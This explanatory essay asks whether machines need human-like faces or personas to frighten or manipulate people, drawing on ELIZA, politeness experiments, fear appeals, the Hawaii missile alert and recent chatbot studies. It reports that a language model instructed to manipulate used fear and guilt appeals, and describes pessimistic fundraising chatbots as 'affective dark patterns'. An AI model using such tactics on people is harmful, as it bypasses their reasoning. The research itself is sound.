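# Does a machine need a human-like face or persona to frighten or manipulate people?

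## The question and its terms

Designers often give machines human-like features, such as a name, a friendly tone, a voice, a face on a screen or a body with arms. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction have studied these cues since the 1990s and have found that people apply social habits such as politeness to ordinary computers. A common assumption is that a machine must seem human before it can frighten, encourage or manipulate anyone. If that is wrong, the worry extends beyond chatbots, avatars and robots to software that never addresses anyone, such as a news feed or a page of search results.

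In May 2025 an Arizona judge sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting. Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated avatar of Pelkey addressed the court and his killer. The avatar had his face and an imitation of his voice, and his sister wrote the script, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. It began by saying that AI had re-created it, according to The New York Sun's *Arizona Family Brings Slain Man Back to Life With AI*, and then spoke of forgiveness. The judge said the video moved him. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, more than the nine and a half prosecutors had requested, Good Morning America reported.

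In the second case, software reordered posts without writing anything or speaking to anyone. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had volunteers install a browser extension that, for a week, moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in their X feeds. People who saw more of these posts reported more anger and sadness as they scrolled, and colder feelings toward the other party, while people who saw fewer reported the reverse. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of the site.

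The evidence is better for the feed than for the avatar, even though the avatar looks far better equipped to frighten or steer a person. Piccardi and colleagues could compare altered feeds with unaltered ones, but nobody can observe how the same judge would have sentenced the same man without the video. Even the direction of any effect is unclear, because dozens of relatives also gave statements, many of them angry, and the sentence exceeded the prosecutors' request after a message of forgiveness. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the defence lawyer, who filed a notice of appeal, asked how far the judge had relied on the video, but it is impossible to tell from one case without a comparison.

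### Degrees of human-likeness

Between a reordered feed and a dead man's face lie several intermediate designs:

1. **Ranking with no words of its own.** Software decides which posts or results come first.
2. **Impersonal text.** An alert, an article or a list of results, which no character appears to speak.
3. **Conversational text.** A system answers the user in writing, without a face or voice, as the ELIZA program did in 1966.
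4. **A named persona.** The system presents a stable character, such as a financial adviser called David.
5. **A voice.** The user hears the system speak.
6. **A face or body.** This covers a wide range. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) describes visual cues running from two dots for eyes to a realistic face modelled on a known person.
7. **A claim to be human.** The system presents itself as a person.

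This order is only a convenience, since a system can claim to be human in a typed sentence, while the Pelkey avatar had a face and a voice and disclosed that it was artificial. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) instead sorts systems by what they claim. At the lowest level, a system makes no claim to human qualities. At the next, it has human-like features but reminds users that it is a machine. Higher up, it says "I" and implies goals of its own without correcting the user, and at the top it claims feelings, desires or a lasting self. The Pelkey avatar fits this scheme awkwardly because it disclosed its origin and then, a few sentences later, said it believed in God.

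Wording alone can also make text more or less human-like. DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, classify the expressions that have this effect, drawing on earlier lists that include self-references and statements about a relationship with the user. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, give the example of a water bottle labelled "drink me", which may draw a more social reaction than one labelled "drink it".

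All of these are features of the machine, whereas anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or feelings to something that is not human, happens in the user. Babel and colleagues distinguish the two because people will name even a robot vacuum cleaner that nobody designed to look alive. Lombard and Xu go further and propose that every media technology has some potential to seem like a social being, including phone alerts and clock chimes. So "does a machine need to seem human?" can mean either "must designers build in human-like cues?" or "must users perceive something like a person, with or without such cues?" An experiment that removes the face and the name answers only the first of these questions.

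Many studies also change several cues at once. If a warm, smiling avatar called Anna persuades more people than a plain paragraph does, the cause could be the warmth, the smile, the name or the conversation, and some of these may work only together. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, separated three cues in an experiment with 1,256 people who asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot code, and a human-like or machine-like way of communicating. The researchers tested all eight combinations, so they could compare the two settings of each cue while averaging over the other two.

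Human-like communication did most to make the chatbot seem human. The photo had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name alone had no measurable effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of friendly wording from that of non-verbal signals, such as the dots that indicate thinking, because the communication cue combined them. No cue, alone or in combination, had a detectable direct effect on trust. People who perceived the chatbot as more human did trust it more, but the experiment did not assign those perceptions at random, and people inclined to trust a chatbot may also be inclined to see it as human.

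### Four kinds of outcome

"Influence" covers outcomes that can come apart.

An *emotional effect* is a change in what someone feels, such as the anger that people in the feed experiment reported while scrolling. *Persuasion* changes a belief, attitude or action through communication, as when a voter who opposes a housing policy reads an argument about it and comes to support it. *Compliance* means doing what a system asks or advises, whatever one thinks of the system. A person who buys a supplement because a chatbot recommended it has complied, even if she finds the chatbot irritating.

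*Manipulation* is harder to define. The working definition here is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, as when a chatbot invents a deadline so that a customer will buy before thinking. Philosophers dispute the definition, including whether manipulation has to be deliberate. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that it must be deliberate, and treat it as a harmful subset of persuasion.

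Their experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, show why a change in belief should be distinguished from a change in action. Participants either chatted in writing with a language model or turned over static information cards, and could then act on their views. On public policy, chatting changed beliefs and raised willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference in donations. On health, beliefs shifted in some conditions, but neither measure of action differed significantly.

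Whether a message is manipulative is also a separate question from whether it influences people. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal to argue for. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy.

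Liking a machine is also different from being influenced by it. Lombard and Xu describe an experiment by Lee (2010) in which users found a computer more socially attractive and more trustworthy when it used cartoon characters instead of plain text, but its flattery was no more effective.

### The argument for necessity

The assumption that a machine must seem human is seldom spelled out. Its strongest version has two premises:

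1. Fear, hope and trust of the relevant kind are responses to a social being.
2. People respond to a machine as a social being only if it looks or acts human.

If both hold, a machine that neither looks nor acts human cannot produce fear, hope or trust of that kind.

The first premise depends on what "the relevant kind" means. Someone can fear a speaker, or fear what a message reports. A flood warning frightens people because of the water, whoever or whatever issued it. A defender of the premise can reply that this is a different sort of fear, but if "relevant" simply means "directed at a social being", the premise is true by definition and doesn't settle whether an impersonal alert can terrify a town. The argument covers manipulation only with the further premise that manipulation must work through one of these social responses.

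The second premise resembles the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed in 2002 for virtual reality. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) describes the model, in which a figure always has social influence if people believe a human controls it, but a figure they know to be a program has influence only if its behaviour is realistic enough. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argue instead that people apply social rules automatically when a situation contains social cues, and that natural language, interactivity or a familiar social role can be cue enough. Much of the evidence for their account comes from conventional computers with no human-like interface. People rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they would spare the feelings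 of a person in front of them.

von der Pütten and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. They led some participants to believe that a person controlled an on-screen listener and others that a program did, and they varied whether the listener gave feedback while the participant talked. The belief made barely any difference, whereas the feedback affected both how people judged the listener and how they behaved. This counts against the special weight that the threshold model gives to believing in a human controller. It does not show that human-like behaviour is unimportant, and it leaves open what happens with no visible figure at all.

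The argument therefore depends largely on what "acts human" means. If it means having a face, a voice or a consistent character, the second premise is a strong claim, and the politeness experiments are evidence against it. If answering in ordinary sentences is enough, the premise is more plausible, but it no longer follows that a machine needs a face or persona, because a plain text chatbot would also count as acting human.

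The feed case also tests the argument, because the ranking software neither looked nor acted human and people still became angrier. A defender can reply that humans had written the posts, so the anger may have been a response to social beings. That reply preserves the first premise, but the defender must then concede that a machine can change what people feel by choosing which humans they hear from. This is influence without a speaker, in which nobody appears to address the user and the selection or arrangement of material influences them.

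A weaker claim than necessity is that human-likeness *strengthens* influence. Lombard and Xu call a face or a human-sounding voice "sufficient but not necessary" to evoke a social response, and they expect more human cues to make that response more likely. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) raise a related worry that fluent and empathetic chatbots could be seductive. Someone can accept all of this and still think that a paragraph of text with no face or persona can frighten people. Human-likeness could also weaken influence, for instance if a nearly human face repels the user. Evidence that an avatar influences people more than text does supports the claim that human-likeness strengthens influence, but not the claim that it is necessary.

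### How large is an effect?

Studies report effects in several units, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 25 of 100 people sign a petition after reading information cards, and 40 of 100 sign after a chat. The *percentage-point change* is 40 minus 25, or 15 points.

An *odds ratio* compares the odds in the two groups, where odds are the number who acted divided by the number who did not. After the chat the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and after the cards they are 25 to 75, or 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. People were 1.6 times as likely to sign after the chat (40 versus 25), not twice as likely. The number of people affected also depends on how many would have signed anyway. If that is only 2 in 100, an odds ratio of 2 raises it to just under 4.

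A *standardised effect size* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. It allows comparison between studies that use different scales. In the experiment by Reani and colleagues, human-like communication raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 1.64 gives an effect size of 0.18, which is small by the usual convention. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the human-like group would give a higher rating than one from the machine-like group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

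Some studies report results as points on their own scale. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts, anger rose by about 5 points out of 100. This is a change in the average intensity of anger and does not mean that 5% more people became angry.

These numbers mean little without a *control group*, people who go through the same study without the feature under test. The feed experiment ran during the 2024 American election campaign, when feelings toward the other party could have changed in a week for many reasons. Its control participants installed the same extension and waited through the same short delay, so a difference between the groups suggests that the reordering caused it.

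What a study measures also depends on its control group. Akbulut and colleagues compared chat with one-sided cards, so their odds ratios measure the effect of chat beyond that of slanted, impersonal text. That effect was sometimes negative. On health, people who already leaned toward the favoured supplement, or had no preference, were less likely to strengthen that view after talking to the model given only a goal than after reading the cards.

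Directly testing both whether a human-like face or persona is necessary and whether it strengthens the effect requires at least three groups. One gets no message, one reads a text, and one hears the same words from an avatar. Suppose 20% of the first group follow the advice, 30% of the second and 36% of the third, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance. The 10-point difference between the first two groups is evidence that the avatar isn't necessary for that outcome, and the further 6 points are the avatar's added effect.

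## Why plain text can seem to come from someone

The second premise of the necessity argument is that people respond to a machine as a social being only if it looks or acts human. An experiment published in 1944 by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, at Smith College, is evidence against the "looks" half. They showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes, and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. All the others described living beings, usually people. In a typical account, the large triangle was a bully who fought the small triangle and chased the disc around a house.

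The shapes had no faces, limbs or words, so the impression must have come mostly from the movement. When one shape set off just after another and followed its path, viewers saw a chase. This is consistent with a weak version of the "acts human" half of the premise, since Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements to look purposeful. Presumably none of the students believed that a triangle was angry, even if they described it that way, and the experiment did not test whether the film changed what anyone felt or did.

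### A program that turned statements into questions

Written conversation gives people more cues that suggest a person than moving shapes do. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions.

In one of Weizenbaum's examples, a user types "It seems that you hate me". The program searches the sentence for words on a ranked list and finds "you". One pattern stored under that keyword matches any sentence in which "me" comes after "you", and the program uses it to split the sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It then puts the third piece into a template attached to the pattern, "What makes you think I ___ you?", and prints "What makes you think I hate you?"

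This procedure does not depend on what "hate" means. If the user had typed "blorp" instead, the program would have printed "What makes you think I blorp you?" When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

The therapist role also did much to make the program's text seem to come from someone. Weizenbaum chose it because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of them. The user assumes the question has a purpose and so credits the program with intelligence it lacks.

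Most users quickly treated ELIZA as a person and told it deeply personal secrets, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she exchanged a few lines with it. People now call this tendency to read a mind into simple conversational software the ELIZA effect. The evidence from the 1960s is anecdotal. It shows that a program didn't need a face or voice for users to treat it as a person, but it can't show how people respond to text with no character, because ELIZA had a name and a role and called itself "I".

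### Manners toward a desktop computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University led a more systematic programme of research, known as "computers are social actors". They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* reports that users in these experiments preferred computers that displayed flattering text, liked a computer better if it praised other computers than if it praised itself, and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team.

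The politeness experiment, which Nass and two colleagues published in 1994, tested whether people try not to offend a computer, as they would with an interviewer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail.

Each student worked alone with a tutoring computer, which displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. The experimenter told the students that the computer chose facts to suit each person's knowledge, although everyone got the same 20. The students then took a twelve-question test. The computer marked the same eight answers correct for everyone and displayed praise for its own teaching, to make it clear that a favorable opinion would be the polite one. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Ten did so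 on the tutoring computer, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten with pencil and paper.

Students who answered on the tutoring computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered next door. The first group's answers also varied less between students, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

The result was surprising because the interface barely resembled a person. It had no pictures or sound. The text used "this computer" instead of "I", never addressed students by name and never mentioned feelings. Its only social cues were its words, its responses to input and its role as a tutor.

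### Habit and its rivals

People who behave this way generally deny that computers have feelings or deserve good manners. Nass and Youngme Moon explained this mismatch with "mindlessness", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for following a familiar routine without checking whether it fits the situation. Words and turn-taking trigger the routine for dealing with a person, and the user overlooks the evidence that nobody is there. Reeves and Nass also argued from evolution that only living creatures produced rich social behaviour for nearly all of human history, so people's automatic response to it never had to distinguish people from machines. They concluded that everyone would respond this way and that experience with computers would not stop it.

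One alternative explanation is that users sincerely believe the computer has a mind, but this is hard to reconcile with their denials. Another is that they are being polite to the programmer. The politeness experiment is evidence against this, because the same people had presumably programmed both computers, but only the tutoring computer got the kinder ratings.

The third explanation is that people learn separate habits for dealing with machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes this revision of the theory, in which people start with the habits they use with each other and, through repeated use, gradually replace them with habits specific to media. Unlike the evolutionary account, it allows responses to change as a technology becomes familiar.

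Some evidence does support the mindlessness explanation. In research Eun-Ju Lee published in 2010, people liked a computer more when it flattered them, but they also grew suspicious of its claims and were more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. This would be expected if people respond socially with little effort but need attention to correct that response.

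### The replication that failed

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, using the original scripts but leaving out the pencil-and-paper group. The average score was 5.7 whether participants answered on the tutoring computer or on the one next door. The repeat also didn't find the original difference in how much answers varied.

The replication is much stronger evidence than the original. With ten people in each group, the 1994 gap works out at about one and a half standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a study of manners. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The replication would almost certainly have detected a gap near that size, but it could have missed one of perhaps a third of a standard deviation or less.

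Heyselaar cautions that people now expect computers to share data through the cloud, so participants may have assumed that the tutoring computer would have access to ratings typed next door, and been polite in both rooms. This caveat deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it fits the scores surprisingly well. Both groups in 2022 scored about the same as the polite group in 1994. But comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries provides weak evidence, and nobody asked participants what they assumed.

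Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, and a machine that taught, marked and praised was new to them. Similarly, robot tutors for children have an early advantage over ordinary teaching that fades after about three weeks. Age differences also fit this explanation. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It attributes this to younger people having become desensitised to social cues from computers. Heyselaar's participants were 22.7 years old on average, so their null result doesn't tell us much about older adults.

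If novelty is the explanation, social responses to chatbots should fade as well. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* counters that chatbots are still emerging and send much richer social cues than a 1990s desktop computer could. The first point accepts Heyselaar's explanation and implies only that the responses will fade later. But if rich cues sustain the response, familiarity need not end it. Neither side has a decisive test. Novelty is also an unreliable explanation when researchers apply it after the fact. In Heyselaar's review, robots count as new technology in a 2016 study that found a social response and as familiar technology in a 2021 study that didn't.

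The replication does undermine the politeness experiment as evidence that people respond socially to bare text on a screen, with no "I" and almost no conversation. The experiment was among the best evidence for this, but it now supports at most the claim that some people do so at some times. The replication also casts some doubt on a related experiment by Moon (2000), which relied on the same contrast between one desktop computer and another. In Moon's experiment, people were more willing to buy products when the computer presenting them was the one that had earlier exchanged confidences with them.

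### Reading a personality from chatbot text

Modern chatbots converse much more like humans. In *When AI feels more human*, Turkish users compared ChatGPT to a psychologist, a professor or a friend. Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) found that simple conversational cues in short messages changed the personality readers perceived in a chatbot (*Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*).

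Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz studied these impressions in more detail in a November 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They gathered 140 written self-descriptions in German, half from 70 people and half from seven language models, including two versions of ChatGPT. The prompts covered hopes for the future, reactions to stress and how others see the writer. Ten people and six language models then rated the personality of each text's author and judged whether the author was human.

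The human raters correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a text 83.14% of the time, compared with 66.90% for the models and 50% for guessing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*. Length was one of the clues, and people did worse when the researchers compared texts of similar length, Nautilus reported. The human raters still scored the chatbots' texts more favourably than the human ones on all five of the main personality traits, most of all on emotional stability, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*.

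Körner and colleagues concluded that people treat chatbots as though they had personalities even when they know that a machine wrote the text, and warned that this could lead to excessive trust. The first claim goes somewhat beyond what ratings can establish, because people asked how conscientious an author seems may still give a rating if they think the question is silly. The texts were also about as personal as machine text can be, since the researchers had asked each model to describe itself. A weather report from the same model might not have given any impression of personality. Personality ratings also don't measure trust, and the researchers left to future work the question of how perceived personality affects the way people deal with chatbots.

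An earlier experiment suggests that knowing the source makes some difference. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and Cao (2023) instructed language models to adopt particular personalities and write stories, then asked people to identify the traits. Readers recognised some of them with up to 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell significantly when the researchers told them that an AI was the author. The two findings are compatible, because readers can form an impression of a machine's character even if they judge its traits less accurately.

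The models in the Mainz study also answered consistently. When the researchers repeated the personality questionnaires a day later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they judged this comparable to the usual figure for people. So readers may be picking up a real regularity in the text, whether or not a designer intended it, though this doesn't mean that a model has a personality in the human sense.

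### Where there is no speaker to perceive

*AIs have ‘personalities’* (Triantoro, 2026) distinguishes a system's designed personality, which developers build into it, from its perceived personality, which users experience. The two can differ, and "the absence of a designed persona is not the absence of a perceived personality".

Because plain text can seem to come from someone, it is hard to design an experiment that tests whether influence needs a persona. If a text chatbot persuades people just as well as an avatar speaking the same words, the face and voice were unnecessary for that outcome. The persona may still have mattered, because readers may have felt that someone was talking to them, and that feeling may account for all of the persuasion. A text chatbot is therefore a low-persona condition at best, and someone who thinks that influence requires a perceived speaker can count every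 persuasive text chatbot as support.

Better tests use material that people see as a channel for information rather than its source. This distinction is part of the "computers are social actors" theory, which predicts a social response only when a machine gives enough social cues and users see it as more than a channel. Flood alerts and pages of search results give few such cues. Neither is free of speakers, since an alert usually comes from a named agency and search results quote pages that people wrote. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking participants afterwards whether anyone seemed to be addressing them.

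Users may not even notice that a feed has been reordered. Most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues said they had noticed no effect, so they could hardly have read a personality into the new order.

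## Fear and hope produced without a face

The first premise of the necessity argument is that fear, hope and trust of the relevant kind are responses to a social being. An emergency alert is a good test of this premise because it is impersonal text. On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter immediately and said that this was not a drill. The all-clear came 38 minutes later.

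*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* sorts tweets from that morning by theme. One person had woken to the alert, started crying and phoned their parents. Another told their followers that they were scared and loved them all. Others asked whether the threat was real. In these examples, people expressed anger at whoever had sent the alert, and at how long it had taken to correct, only after the correction.

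The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured the reaction on a larger scale by analysing 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. While people waited for the missile, the anxiety in their tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*. For some, anxiety stayed high for at least two days, even though 35,000 users had passed on official corrections.

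The Psychologist reports that anxiety lingered most among people who had seemed least anxious beforehand. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, since people with unusually low scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next. Tweets also show only what people chose to write. But a sudden rise in anxiety during those 38 minutes is hard to explain without the alert.

The authority of the agency behind the alert surely mattered, and the same words from an unknown number would probably have frightened fewer people. A defender of the premise could say that people were therefore responding to the agency. But its authority made the alert credible, and people can believe a warning without thinking of its source as a social being, as they do when a smoke alarm makes them run out of the house.

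### Three questions behind an emotion

Many psychologists would explain the fear in Hawaii with the appraisal account of emotion, which Richard Lazarus began to develop in the 1960s. On this account, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates a situation, including whether it matters to them, whether it is good or bad for them, and whether they can cope with it. People can make these evaluations quickly and without noticing. Someone who read the alert in Honolulu would have judged that it mattered enormously, that it was terrible, and that they could do almost nothing about it. A reader in Norway was in no danger and might have felt only concern for others.

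None of the three questions mentions a speaker, although a speaker can change the answers. A doctor's warning about a mole is more believable than a stranger's, and a man with a knife is himself the danger. On this account, a persona is one possible cause of fear. The account predicts that a message with no persona will frighten people if it convinces them that something bad is coming and they can't do much about it.

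Text alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic fit this prediction. In *Changes in Daily Life during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, older South Koreans with chronic diseases told interviewers that daily texts reporting the number of new cases made them anxious. One said she could not relax when she saw the texts because she could be next. A number alone had prompted her to raise the first appraisal question almost word for word.

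Repeated warnings may lose some of this power. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* compares news articles with the tweets that shared them. Each one-unit increase in an article's score for anxious words was associated with 2.65 times the odds of anxious language in the tweet. The odds of an anxious tweet were lower once the death toll had reached the upper half of its range, even though the real danger was greater then. The study was observational, so anxious people may have picked more alarming articles to share.

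### What experiments find about frightening messages

Public health campaigns often use *fear appeals*, messages meant to frighten people into following a recommendation by stressing what will happen if they don't. Theories of how they work resemble the appraisal account. In the extended parallel process model, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* outlines, readers first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If so, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear, for example by dismissing the message.

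The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. People who received a fear appeal moved further toward the recommendation than comparison groups did, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the fear-appeal group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

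Fear appeals worked better when they described severe consequences and stressed the reader's own risk. One leaflet on breast cancer, for example, said that one woman in fourteen develops the disease and added that the reader ran that risk too. Appeals also worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective or that they were able to take it, and when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habit.

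The meta-analysis supports the idea that content drives the effect, but it was not designed to compare fear appeals with and without a visible speaker, so it can't show that a face adds nothing. It is also weaker evidence about fear than its title suggests, because only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened people were. The rest varied how frightening the message was meant to be and measured what followed.

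The warnings in an experiment on computer security are closer to impersonal text. In *When information security depends on font size*, nearly 1,500 people took part in five groups, which differed in how threatening the warning was and how much it stood out. A prominent, highly threatening warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to act than an inconspicuous, mild one. The differences were small, with group membership accounting for about 2.5% of the variation in fear. The groups did not differ detectably in how vulnerable people felt, which fits poorly with the appraisal account's prediction that fear rises because people see themselves as more at risk. But the researchers discarded their measure of perceived severity as unreliable, so they could test only part of the account.

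Researchers have argued for decades about whether fear appeals are a good idea. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that frightening people triggers defensive reactions and rarely works, while supporters cite favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message did not reassure people that the remedy would work. The dispute matters less here than it seems to, because people react defensively only if the message alarms them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether frightened people do as the message asks.

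There is less evidence on that question. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024, and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* gives one reason why a frightened driver might not slow down. Emotion may work largely as feedback, rather than directly producing any particular action. A driver who has had a scare while overtaking on a bend, for example, would learn not to overtake on that sort of bend again.

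### A gloomy chatbot

Chatbots can frighten or depress people with text too, and can adapt it to each reply. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people in the UK and the EU chat for three minutes with an agent raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had no face or voice. The researchers wrote eight versions of its instructions, combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. Afterwards, participants chose how much of an imaginary €10 to give to the charity.

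Participants who talked to a pessimistic version rated their own feelings 1.85 points less positive on a nine-point scale and felt less in control. They also found the agent less trustworthy and less competent. The agent's manner and type of argument had weaker effects, perhaps because they were harder to notice. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the agent's attitude, but only 59% could tell whether it was meant to be authoritative or submissive.

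The effect on donations was much less certain. The amounts did not differ significantly across the eight versions. When the researchers compared only the two attitudes, people gave slightly more to the pessimistic agents, but the difference was borderline significant and attitude accounted for about 1% of the variation.

Genç and colleagues suggest that the gloomy agents may have put people in a bad mood that they tried to relieve by giving. They propose the term "affective dark patterns" for designs that exploit this. The experiment gives little support to the mood explanation. Across the sample, people who felt better gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. That correlation doesn't establish a cause, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if people gave because they felt bad.

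The change in mood also shouldn't be credited to style alone, because the content differed too. The instructions for the pessimistic versions told the agent to dwell on loss and death and never to mention hope, while the optimistic versions told success stories. People may have felt worse because they had just read about dying animals, as an appraisal theorist would expect.

All eight versions of the chatbot had the same name, Alex, and the same job as a charity fundraiser, so the experiment can't show what the persona contributed. It does show that a chatbot can worsen someone's mood without a face or a voice. Akbulut and colleagues found that a language model will appeal to fear when researchers tell it to manipulate people.

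### Hope on a slot machine

On the appraisal account, people feel hope when they want something and think it possible but uncertain. A slot machine can offer such a prospect without words. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Luke Clark and colleagues, 2009) studied losses that look almost like wins. In its simplified game, either the player or the computer chose a picture on the left-hand reel, and then the right-hand reel spun. The player won money if it stopped on the same picture. If it stopped one position away, that was a near-miss.

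Players found near-misses less pleasant than other losses, yet near-misses made them want to continue more. This effect depended on a mistaken sense of control. It appeared only when players had chosen the picture themselves, although the choice did not change their chances. Brain scans showed that near-misses also activated some of the regions that responded to wins. Clark and colleagues measured the wish to keep playing, which is not quite the same as hope. Still, where a reel stopped made players more willing to continue after a loss, even though nobody seemed to be speaking to them.

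It is unclear whether near-misses affect behaviour. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Jeffrey Pisklak, Joshua Yong and Marcia Spetch (2020) tested whether near-misses keep people and pigeons responding after the wins stop, and found no such effect in either. So near-misses may raise the desire to play without making people play for longer.

Paolo Riva, Simona Sacchi and Marco Brambilla (2015) gave some participants a description of a slot machine that made it sound as if it had a mind. Across their experiments, these participants gambled more than those who had read an ordinary description, and excitement seemed to account for part of the difference. This supports the claim that human-likeness strengthens a machine's influence, but not the claim that it is necessary for influence, because people also gambled after reading the ordinary description.

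### Fear of the machine itself

In Hawaii, people feared a missile, not the phones on which they read the warning. People can also fear a machine itself. Sometimes they fear it as a hazard, as a pedestrian might fear that a driverless car will fail to brake, and they don't have to believe the car has a mind. A machine can also disturb people because it seems to be some sort of creature. The argument that a machine needs a human-like face or persona to frighten people is more plausible for this second kind of fear.

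The best-known idea about unease with robots is the *uncanny valley*, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. People warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, but become uneasy when it looks almost human. Mori's idea concerned appearance and movement, but Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012) that the unease comes from *mind perception*, the impression that something can think or feel.

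In one experiment, people watched a video of a robot called Kaspar, either from the front, where it had a human-like face, or from behind, where its wiring was visible. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving. They were also more inclined to think it could feel, which accounted for at least part of their unease.

In the second experiment, people saw no robot or face and only read about a powerful computer. In one version it was simply powerful, in another it could plan and act by itself, and in a third it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The computer that could feel unnerved people most, so a written description was enough to produce the effect.

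A third experiment described a man instead of a machine. People found him more unnerving if he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. Together, the results suggest that people expect humans to have feelings and machines to have none, and are disturbed when either violates that expectation.

In Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler's *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind* (2017), 92 participants watched the same recorded scene in virtual reality, in which two digital characters had an emotional and empathetic conversation. The researchers changed only what participants believed. They told some that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they also varied whether the characters were supposedly following a script or acting for themselves. The scene was eeriest to participants who thought they were watching artificial intelligences acting on their own.

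This need not conflict with the experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues, in which believing that a person was in control barely changed how people responded to an on-screen listener. The two studies measured different things, and someone can behave politely toward a program while still finding it creepy.

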